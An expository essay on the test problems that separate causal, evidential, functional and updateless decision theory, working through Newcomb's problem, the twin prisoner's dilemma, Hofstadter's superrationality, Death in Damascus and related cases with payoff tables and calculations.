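# The Test Problems That Separate Rival Decision Theories

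## The theories under test and the problem they first disagreed about

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. It usually describes a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the options open to her, states are the ways the world might be for all she knows, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. She assigns a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, a number for how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. The orthodox rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

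The rule allows the probability of a state to depend on the act, but philosophers disagree about what "depend" should mean. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts whatever the act would be evidence for. Functional decision theory (FDT), a much newer proposal, counts whatever depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

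The theories give the same advice to someone buying insurance or packing an umbrella. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state in *Functional Decision Theory* that the theories agree whenever everything that correlates with the agent's act does so because the act causes it. A test problem is a short case invented to break this condition and make the theories recommend different acts. It can support one of them only if people have a firm judgment about what the agent should do. If they do, defenders of a theory that recommends otherwise need to explain why.

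A bad argument against studying shows where the theories disagree. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she may as well enjoy herself. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. After a week of study, passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −8. After a week of fun, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has −0.6. Her mistake was to treat passing as fixed when studying changes its probability.

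So comparing acts state by state is sound only if the states are independent of the acts, which can mean two things. States are probabilistically independent of acts if learning which act the agent performs would not change the probability of any state, and causally independent if the act has no influence on the state. In the student's table, the states depend on the acts in both senses, so her case gives no reason to choose between the two. Newcomb's problem does give a reason, because its states are causally independent of the acts but probabilistically dependent on them.

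### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor that has been right about such choices 99% of the time forecast what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that she would one-box. Then it went away. The agent knows all of this. For simplicity, her utility is proportional to the money she gets.

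| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The lower row is better by $1,000 in either column, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning it does better whichever state of the world is held fixed. But if the agent weights the columns by how likely each is given her choice, one-boxing looks far better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick presented the case as a conflict between these two standard principles, dominance and the maximization of expected utility, which people had thought agreed with each other.

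### Three formulas

The three theories fit a common pattern. The formulas below use the notation of Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where *a* is an act, *s* is a state, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome they produce, and Σ is a sum over all states.

- EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)
- CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given do(Act = *a*)) × *u*(*a*, *s*)
- FDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given do(FDT(P, G) = *a*)) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

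Only the probability changes from line to line.

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. If the agent one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for one-boxing in their EDT calculation, but give the correct $990,000 in the same calculation for FDT.) The formula is undefined, however, for an action that has probability zero. An agent already certain that she will two-box has no value for one-boxing to compare, and EDT permits her to two-box.

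CDT replaces conditioning with an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote as "do". In a causal graph of the problem, arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's predisposition has arrows to the predictor's forecast and to her act, the forecast has an arrow to the contents of the box, and the contents and the act both have arrows to her winnings. To evaluate do(one-box), she sets the act to one-boxing, ignores the arrow leading into it, and updates only its effects, which here means her winnings. The forecast and the contents of the box stay the same. If the box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any *p*.

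A clear-headed two-boxer knows that she is about to take both boxes and that the predictor is good, so she sets *p* at 0.01 and expects $11,000, as EDT calculates. The theories differ on what she gives up by taking both boxes. EDT compares her $11,000 with the $990,000 expected from one-boxing. CDT compares it with the $10,000 she would expect if she left the $1,000 and the contents of the opaque box stayed the same.

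Robert Stalnaker proposed the idea behind CDT in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. He suggested calculating with the probability that a state *would* obtain if one acted, instead of its probability given the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a worked-out version in 1978. In their terms, EDT measures an act's value as news, while CDT measures its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. Later versions by Brian Skyrms and Lewis build the causal facts into the states instead of using conditionals about what would happen. All these versions of CDT recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

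FDT intervenes on a graph, as CDT does, but at a different place. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to do so, but both displays depend on the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is a special case of it. For example, if a scribe copies down what one calculator shows, the copy also depends on the sum. Coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the one in Paris with a green one would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

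A predictor that forecasts well by modelling the agent is like the second calculator. In the third formula, FDT(P, G) is a variable for the output of the agent's own decision procedure, run on her probabilities P and a graph G of logical and causal dependencies. Setting that output to "one-box" changes both her act and the forecast, so the box is full with probability 0.99 and the value is $990,000. Setting it to "two-box" gives $11,000, so FDT one-boxes. EDT assigns the same two values.

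One objection is that an agent who reasons this way will be almost certain that the million is already there, and so should take the extra thousand as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to consider taking it, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different output, and in that case the predictor, which modelled the procedure, has probably left the box empty. She can reason this way without believing that her choice sends a signal back in time.

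FDT's verdict on Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor achieves its accuracy, which the usual statement of the problem doesn't specify. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor that looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both, because the forecast doesn't depend on her decision procedure. EDT should agree if she knows her own eye colour, because her choice then tells her nothing new about the forecast.

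### Is dominance a neutral argument?

Two-boxers can argue their case by supposing, as Schwarz does, that the agent has a friend who helped the predictor fill the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what an adviser with all the facts would tell her to do, and if she would follow the signal, she can do so without looking at it. One-boxers usually reply that they end up richer.

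Yudkowsky and Soares attack the dominance argument. They compare holding the forecast fixed while the act varies to imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. They argue that each theory has its own way of imagining the alternatives, and therefore its own notion of dominance, so "two-boxing dominates" just restates CDT's way of imagining them. This seems right as a point about what the dominance argument can prove, because state-by-state comparison needs independent states, and the theories disagree about which kind of independence is needed. But the point supports FDT less than it might appear to, since a causal decision theorist can grant that dominance is not neutral between the theories and still insist that the contents of a sealed box should be held fixed.

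Nozick reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was. A 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, found them still divided, with 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one. By the standard set out above, Newcomb's problem is a poor test because, although it shows exactly where the theories disagree, there is no shared judgment to check them against.

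### How good the predictor has to be

The near-perfect predictor makes the story feel like science fiction, and it turns out to be dispensable. Let *q* be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever act the agent chooses. EDT one-boxes when

*q* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 + *q* × 1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so the condition becomes (2*q* − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or *q* > 0.5005. If the predictor is right exactly 50.05% of the time, both acts have an expected value of $500,500 and an EDT agent is indifferent. If the predictor is more accurate than that, she leaves the $1,000 behind.

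Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general result. Let *r* be the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger. The theories disagree whenever the predictor's average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. Reliability is averaged because the predictor may be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. If it is right with probability *x* about one-boxers and *y* about two-boxers, EDT recommends one-boxing when *x* exceeds (1 − *y*) + *r*, so only the sum of *x* and *y* matters. For example, if *r* is below 0.1, the theories disagree even when the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and only 20% of two-boxers.

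The threshold is low because the prizes are very unequal. If the transparent box held $500,000, it would be 75%. Money also has diminishing value for most people, which raises *r* slightly, as Lewis notes. FDT has the same threshold as long as the forecast tracks the agent's procedure as closely as it tracks her act. CDT has no threshold. Its defenders hold that even if the predictor were infallible, the one-boxer who collects her million would have done better by taking both boxes.

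Lewis concluded that the clash requires only something that resembles the agent slightly more than would be expected by chance. This might be another person rather than an uncanny being.

### Acts and policies

A fourth theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), has the agent choose a policy instead of a single act, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong. McAllister (2011) sets out the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before taking any input, the agent computes the expected utility of implementing each possible mapping from inputs to outputs and finds the best one. When an input arrives, she does what that mapping assigns to it, without recalculating in light of what she has learned. In Newcomb's problem, choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act, because she observes nothing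 relevant before she chooses. The two can differ when she does observe something, because the policy that looked best before the observation may assign an act that now looks like a plain loss. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to have FDT range over policies too, though they write their formulas with acts.

### What FDT still owes

The third formula is incomplete. Logic fixes what an agent's decision procedure outputs on a given input, just as it fixes that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate an option the procedure does not choose, the agent has to ask what would follow if it gave an output that it cannot give. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and they have no complete account of how to reason with one.

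Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They considered having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different procedure, but the predictor has modelled the procedure she really uses, so she must still imagine the predictor forecasting as if that procedure behaved differently. In the end they take the graph of dependencies as given. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl has supplied a method for working out causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has an equivalent for logical structure. A full theory would also need a criterion for when two procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT lacks both this criterion and an account of counterpossibles.

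FDT lacks a general account of what would be true if a decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people reason about unproved mathematical claims all the time, including claims that turn out to be contradictions. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, a blog essay sympathetic to FDT, adds that someone who had proposed CDT before there was a decent theory of causation would not have been wrong for that reason. But the essay grants that the gap is large, since it is easy to say what an exact duplicate would do if one's own procedure gave another output, and much harder if the other party runs a moderately different procedure. The gap does little harm in Newcomb's problem, because the story more or less dictates the graph. In cases where reasonable people would draw the graph differently, FDT's verdict is only as reliable as the graph used.

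### What the later cases change

The cases in the following sections alter Newcomb's problem in a few recurring ways. One is to change the source of the correlation between the act and the state of the world. A predictor may model the agent, a duplicate may run the same procedure, or a gene may produce both a habit and a disease. CDT treats all of these alike because the act doesn't cause the prediction, the duplicate's choice or the gene. EDT's plain formula also treats them alike, as long as the act remains evidence about the state. But FDT needs a different graph for the gene than for the predictor, and its verdict changes with the graph.

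Cases also differ in what the agent sees before she chooses. If an EDT agent can look into the opaque box, she conditions on its contents, so her choice is no longer evidence about them and she loses her reason to leave the thousand behind. For an FDT agent, looking inside changes the variable she intervenes on to the output of her procedure *given that observation*, and the forecast can still vary with that output.

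Problems also differ in whether choosing an act is evidence that another act would be better. In Newcomb's problem, CDT favors two-boxing by $1,000 at every value of *p*, so an agent who becomes confident that she will two-box has no reason to reconsider. In an unstable problem, becoming confident that she will choose one act makes another look better, so CDT's verdict can shift while she deliberates. Levinstein and Soares base their case against CDT on unstable problems because people's judgments about them are much less divided than about Newcomb's problem.

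## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The game becomes a test problem for decision theories when the two players think alike.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin who choose in separate rooms, where neither can influence the other. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, and each wants money only for herself. The table shows the agent's payoffs, and the twin's mirror them.

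| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent defects, since her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

An EDT agent cooperates because her choice is excellent evidence about her twin's. If the two choices are certain to match, cooperating gets her $1,000,000 and defecting gets her $1,000.

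An FDT agent gets the same two figures in a different way. Her graph has a variable for the output of the procedure that both players run, with an arrow to each player's choice. Setting that variable to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect.

If someone tells the agent that her twin has already cooperated, an EDT agent no longer has a reason to cooperate, but an FDT agent may still have one. The EDT agent defects for the extra $1,000, just as she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if she could see into the opaque one. The FDT agent has to consider that her twin received no message and so ran the procedure on a different input. Her choice depends on whether the procedure's outputs on the two inputs vary together, which FDT's formula alone doesn't determine.

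### Lewis's argument that this is Newcomb's problem

The payoffs in the table are those of Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued that the two problems differ only in their "inessential trappings". In his version, each prisoner can defect by taking a transparent box that holds $1,000. If a prisoner leaves the box alone, his partner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box.

Three statements therefore describe each prisoner's position. He can take or leave a thousand dollars. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he will. He gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand. The first two statements are also true of an agent in Newcomb's problem, but her million depends on whether she was predicted to leave the thousand.

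Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the agent can't affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, because a machine could pay out according to the result of any process that would have justified one. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. Replicas can be more or less exact, and the easiest one to find is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

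| Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| The $1,000 in the transparent box | The extra $1,000 for defecting |
| The possible $1,000,000 in the opaque box | The $1,000,000 that the partner's cooperation brings |
| Taking both boxes | Defecting |
| Taking only the opaque box | Cooperating |
| The forecast | The partner's choice |
| The predictor's reliability | The probability that the partners choose alike |

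Lewis calls the prisoner's dilemma two Newcomb problems side by side, because each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. If he is right, anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Lewis himself thought it rational to take both boxes, and to defect no matter how alike the partners are or how certain they are that they will choose the same way.

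Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that the equivalence holds for only some prisoner's dilemmas. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects even the side-by-side version. Lewis allowed that every theory recommends defecting if the partners are too unlike, but he still counted this as a version of Newcomb's problem. An ordinary prisoner also has to judge how alike he and his partner are, while the agent in Newcomb's problem knows the predictor's record. These doubts matter less for the twin, because the two are alike by stipulation.

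### Twins that match only some of the time

Suppose the twin's choice matches the agent's with probability *p*, whichever act the agent chooses. Because the payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, EDT has the same break-even point and cooperates when *p* is above 0.5005. The threshold is much higher in a game that pays each player $3 for mutual cooperation and $1 for mutual defection, and pays a lone defector $5 and a lone cooperator nothing. In that game, EDT cooperates only if 3*p* > *p* + 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. CDT defects at any *p* in both games.

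FDT can't work from *p* alone, because its answer depends on why the choices match. Suppose *p* is 0.9 because the twin runs the agent's exact procedure but has a faulty button that reverses its choice 10% of the time. FDT then uses 0.9, as EDT does. It also uses 0.9 if the other player has an 80% chance of being an exact copy and a 20% chance of choosing by coin toss. But suppose the other player is a cousin who has made the same choice as the agent in 90% of similar games. Some of this agreement may arise because the cousins reason the same way, and some because they share a habit, such as pressing the left-hand button when in doubt. FDT should count only the agreement that comes from shared reasoning, but it has no rule for separating the two.

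Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the dependence between them is weaker but still there. That is plausible for a calculator that sometimes fails, since it was meant to compute a definite sum. It is harder to apply to the cousin, whose procedure may resemble the agent's in some steps and differ in others. FDT most needs a method for finding such dependencies in cases like the cousin's, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

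### Does the agent control her copy?

Doubts about similarity disappear if the players are copies of one deterministic computer program. Suppose an engineer copies an AI system that wants money only for itself. She gives the copies identical inputs and places them so far apart that no signal can pass between them before they choose. Each copy can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, which produces the payoffs in the first table. Unless a machine fails, both copies will make the same choice. Even if they were offered a large prize for writing different words on their walls, they would write the same word.

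Some people conclude that each copy in effect controls the other. They point out that a CDT agent who is 99% sure that her copy will defect values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But nobody who understands the set-up should expect $10,000 from cooperating, because the agent gets that figure only by giving weight to impossible outcomes in which the copies act differently.

The philosopher John Leslie defended a similar view much earlier, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991). He imagines a symmetric, deterministic universe in which a double mirrors everything he does. If he kills a bird with a stone, a second bird dies on the other side. He accepts that he doesn't cause the second death, since the double's hand throws the second stone. But he can ensure it by throwing his own, and he calls this relation "quasi-causation". He thinks this relation is more than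 evidence, because the double could not fail to throw. It runs both ways, so the double also ensures what Leslie does.

A causal theorist can reply that the agent learns from her choice what her copy does but doesn't affect it. The copy's choice comes from its own program and inputs, and it would have been the same if a power cut had stopped the agent's machine. If she cooperates, she gets the good news that her copy has cooperated too, but she would have been $1,000 richer if she had defected and her copy had still cooperated.

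Leslie tries to answer this by replacing the copy with an actor who watches you and imitates your choice, failing 8% of the time. The actor's choice depends causally on yours, so even CDT rejects the dominance argument. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth an expected $920,000 and defecting an expected $81,000. Leslie sees no reason for the advice to change if a computer replica matches you equally often without watching you. But the actor responds to your choice and the replica doesn't, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks causal influence is what matters.

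The deterministic case is a harder challenge to CDT than Newcomb's problem. There, a two-boxer can complain that the predictor rewards irrational people, but here nobody examines the players' characters or fills any boxes. CDT also requires supposing that one machine departs from its program while the other runs normally. That supposition is coherent, but a deliberating program isn't deciding whether to malfunction. FDT keeps the copies matched by supposing that the program itself gives a different output, which is logically impossible if the program doesn't in fact give that output. Both theories therefore rely on suppositions that the set-up excludes, and they differ over which one should guide a choice.

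### Hofstadter's superrationality

In a *Scientific American* column of June 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation between people who aren't copies. The column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), describes a contest he ran by letter among twenty friends. Each friend sent in one choice, which counted against each of the other nineteen at the $5, $3, $1 and $0 payoffs used above. Each player would win $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told the players to maximize their own winnings and not to consult anyone.

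Douglas Hofstadter argued that if reason alone settles the question, all rational players will give the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player prefers that everyone cooperate.

Hofstadter held that this applies even if the other players' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her mind about what the other children's envelopes contain, without supposing that their answers have changed. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they are rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on the others to rely on this, and so on.

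Superrational players who think alike can still act differently, because they can all decide to roll dice. Rolling dice doesn't help in the two-player game. If both cooperate with probability *x*, each expects 1 + 3*x* − *x*² dollars, which is highest at *x* = 1. But it does help in a contest Hofstadter describes, where one of twenty people can win a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. If all twenty make the same choice, nobody wins. Each should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up, which gives each a little under a 2% chance of the billion.

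Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to his argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

The result doesn't refute the argument, which concerns players who accept it, but it does affect how a player in that group should have chosen. Suppose *k* of the other nineteen reason exactly as you do and the rest will defect anyway. By cooperating you gain $2 from each of the *k* and lose $1 on each of the others, so cooperating is better only if 2*k* > 19 − *k*, which means *k* must be at least seven. Hofstadter reports that nearly everyone missed the crucial step, so an FDT agent with an accurate view of Hofstadter's friends would have defected.

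One player, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others were like him. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he inferred that about a third of them would cooperate. He worked out that defecting would earn him more, and defected. Hofstadter objected that the others could make the same calculation. Buresh had treated his inclination, but not his final decision, as evidence about them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes experiments by Orbell and Dawes that suggest people often infer what others will do from their own inclinations. In a version of the game that people could decline to play, those who expected cooperation seemed to base this on their own tendency to cooperate, not on any insight into their opponents. But for EDT to recommend cooperating, a player who already knows her own inclination must get further evidence about the others from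 her act, and the act may give her very little.

### Rational players who are not copies

Hofstadter's claim is strongest if every player knows that the others are rational. Many people on both sides accept that such players will act alike. In a paper first presented in 2001, Schmidt-Petri argues that the symmetry of the game already implies this for players who maximize their payoffs, so no supernatural predictor is needed to explain why their choices match. But their choices would also match if they both defected. Tilley (1994), in *Accounting for the “Tragedy” in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, starts from the standard view that fully informed, rational players end up with an outcome they both like less than mutual cooperation.

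A player who reasons from "we will act alike" to "I should cooperate" needs to believe that her partner would cooperate if she did. Shared rationality doesn't guarantee this. If reason recommends defecting, cooperating would be a mistake, and she should expect her rational partner to defect even if she cooperates. If reason recommends cooperating, her partner will cooperate, but the argument was supposed to prove that reason recommends cooperating. Lewis observes in a footnote that partners may be alike because both are rational or because both are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. A player who knows only that both are rational has no reason to think that they would make the same mistakes.

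The argument is stronger if the player doesn't yet know which choice is rational. Her conclusion is then evidence about what another competent reasoner will conclude, just as her answer to a sum is evidence about his. EDT can use this evidence until she becomes certain of the answer. FDT can use it if the two players are computing the same function. But FDT's formula intervenes on the output of the agent's procedure given her beliefs and graph, and two FDT agents with different beliefs give that procedure different inputs. Knowing that both players follow FDT is therefore not enough to link their choices, unless the differences don't affect the choice.

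Howard notes that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport's earlier argument for cooperation requires a player to recognize that her opponent is rational and very similar to her, whereas the dominance argument does not. Programs that prove facts about each other's code can avoid this requirement, because each can make its cooperation depend on what it has proved about the other.

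## Death in Damascus, the psychopath button and other choices that argue against themselves

In unstable problems, unlike in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent who has settled on an act has reason to reconsider, because her decision is evidence that a different act would have better effects.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the classic unstable problem in their 1978 paper on CDT, and Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds dollar values. An agent in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay where she is or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She dies if she and Death are in the same city tomorrow. Otherwise she survives, which she values at $1,000. Death predicts her choices perfectly. He picked his city yesterday and can't change it, and she knows all of this.

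| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

An EDT agent stays in Damascus. Death will be wherever she goes, so she dies either way, and staying is worth $0 while fleeing is worth −$1. An FDT agent stays too, because setting her procedure's output to "flee" also sends Death to Aleppo.

A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed while she compares the two cities, so she needs a credence (a degree of belief) about where he is. Since his forecast is perfect, her credence that he is in Damascus equals her credence *s* that she will stay there. Staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − *s*), and fleeing is worth 999 × *s* − (1 − *s*), or 1,000 × *s* − 1. If she is sure that she will stay, fleeing is worth $999 and staying is worth nothing. If she is sure that she will flee, staying is worth $1,000 and fleeing is worth −$1. The two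 acts have equal value when 1,000 − 1,000 × *s* = 1,000 × *s* − 1, which gives *s* = 0.5005. Each is then worth $499.50.

Philosophers call an act ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who has decided to perform it. For a CDT agent, two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but neither staying nor fleeing is in Death in Damascus.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

One response is that CDT gives no verdict in such cases, but then it isn't a general theory of rational choice. Most causal theorists who discuss these cases instead follow Brian Skyrms, who modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent learns from her own reasoning. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) describes the process as a feedback loop. The agent starts with a credence about what she will do. That credence is evidence about the state of the world, so it affects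 the expected utilities of her acts. Because she expects to follow her theory, those utilities are evidence about what she will do, and she revises her initial credence.

Suppose the agent in Damascus begins 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. She thinks of herself as someone who does what CDT ranks highest, so she becomes more confident that she will flee. But this makes her more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive. She recalculates and adjusts again. As long as she adjusts gradually, and doesn't become certain of an act each time it ranks higher, she settles at a credence of 0.5005 in staying.

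James Joyce argued in 2012 that an agent should act only on beliefs that take account of all the relevant evidence she can get for free. Her own expected utilities are free evidence, so by his argument she should act on the calculation at the point of indifference rather than the first one, which favoured fleeing by $799. Huttegger notes that real deliberation is never free, but thinks the idealization is appropriate for comparing the best versions of the theories.

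Once the agent reaches this point, she knows what to believe about her choice, but causal theorists disagree about what she should then do. Joyce says that she may go to either city. In a 2008 paper, Frank Arntzenius takes CDT to tell her only what to believe at the end of deliberation. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, holds that CDT recommends a state of indecision. He suggests that something below conscious reasoning then selects the act, so she has full control over her indecision but only probabilistic control over what her body does.

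Levinstein and Soares object that a decision theory should guide action, and that a theory that permits the agent to flee lets her pay a dollar to travel to a city where she is certain to die. Each theorist can reply that if she flees, she would have lived by staying. That is true if Death's location is held fixed, but she also knows that she would never in fact have stayed while Death was in Aleppo.

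### A coin that Death cannot forecast

Arif Ahmed added a third option in his 2014 paper *Dicing with Death*. Choosing either city is now free, and a merchant offers to sell the agent a fair coin for $1 that will decide where she goes. Death can forecast whether she will buy the coin, but because it is indeterministic, he can only guess how it will land.

If she doesn't buy, she dies. If she does, she has a 50% chance of living, so buying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. EDT and FDT agents compare this with $0 and buy.

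A CDT agent refuses to pay the dollar to toss the coin. Whatever her credence about Death's location, the values she gives to staying and fleeing add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. Tossing the coin gives her the average of the two minus the dollar, which is always $499. Better deliberation doesn't help, because even at the point of indifference she values each city at $500.

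The $500 is an odd figure to rely on, because an agent in Damascus who values staying at $500 will value it at nothing once she has resolved to stay. By relying on it, she turns down a real chance of surviving. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a two-boxer who has made up her mind expects $11,000, and she still expects it when she reaches for the boxes.

In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation defending CDT, Lu argues that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee every decision but not a coin toss. Lu considers several explanations and concludes that they leave it unclear whether buying the coin is still the intuitive choice. An explanation does seem possible. If the agent is a deterministic program whose code Death has read, and the coin depends on a chance physical event, Death can foresee the agent's decision but not the toss. A causal theorist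 can still insist that Death has already chosen a city, and that going to the other one is better than tossing the coin. But the agent can't use this advice, because whichever city she picks by reasoning is the wrong one.

### Death on Olympus

Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT reject the coin, but Levinstein and Soares allow that another version might accept it. They therefore built a case in which the act that leads to the best outcome is causally dominated, so that every standard version must reject that act.

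The agent can now stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she avoids Death, she becomes immortal, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Death again predicts her perfectly and tells her that he is coming.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
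| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities beat Olympus in every column, so a CDT agent goes to one of them, meets Death there and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb Olympus, expecting to meet Death at the top and get $500.

Levinstein and Soares's claim that people largely agree about unstable problems is plausible for the coin, but less so for Olympus. A CDT agent who chooses Damascus will wish she had gone to Aleppo, but at no point in her deliberation will she wish she had climbed Olympus. She doesn't climb because Death's location is already settled and, wherever Death is, she does better in either city than on the mountain. Two-boxers take the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem for the same kind of reason, so they can accept the reasoning here too, while people who reject it in Newcomb's problem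 already have an objection to CDT.

### The seller who can predict her customers

When critics object that two-boxers end up poorer, two-boxers often reply that the predictor gave them worse options. That reply doesn't work in a case that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, because the agent could leave with exactly what she had.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her forecast is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer cannot randomize unpredictably.

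If the buyer takes a box, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average. It costs $1, so his expected loss is $0.25. EDT and FDT agents buy nothing.

Under CDT, he should buy a box. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his credences that the seller forecast no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she forecast a purchase of box 1, so the probability that it contains money is *p*₀ + *p*₂. By the same reasoning, box 2 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. Under CDT, that box has an expected value of at least $1.50, and buying it has an expected profit of at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he believes that the box is probably empty.

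Deliberating longer can leave the buyer undecided between the boxes, but at least one of them always looks profitable, so he never comes to prefer buying nothing.

The seller can also turn the expected loss into a certain one. Suppose she made her forecast on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one, and expects to lose $0.25. On Monday he treats his Tuesday choice as a future event that he can forecast but not control, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. The trouble comes from his Tuesday choice, since, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, a buyer who followed EDT on Monday and knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

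Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a similar loss. One of two boxes holds $1,000,000 and the other is empty. The agent can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and take one in five minutes. A brain scan has already forecast which box she will take. Under CDT, she should decline the $1,000, which leaves her $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way.

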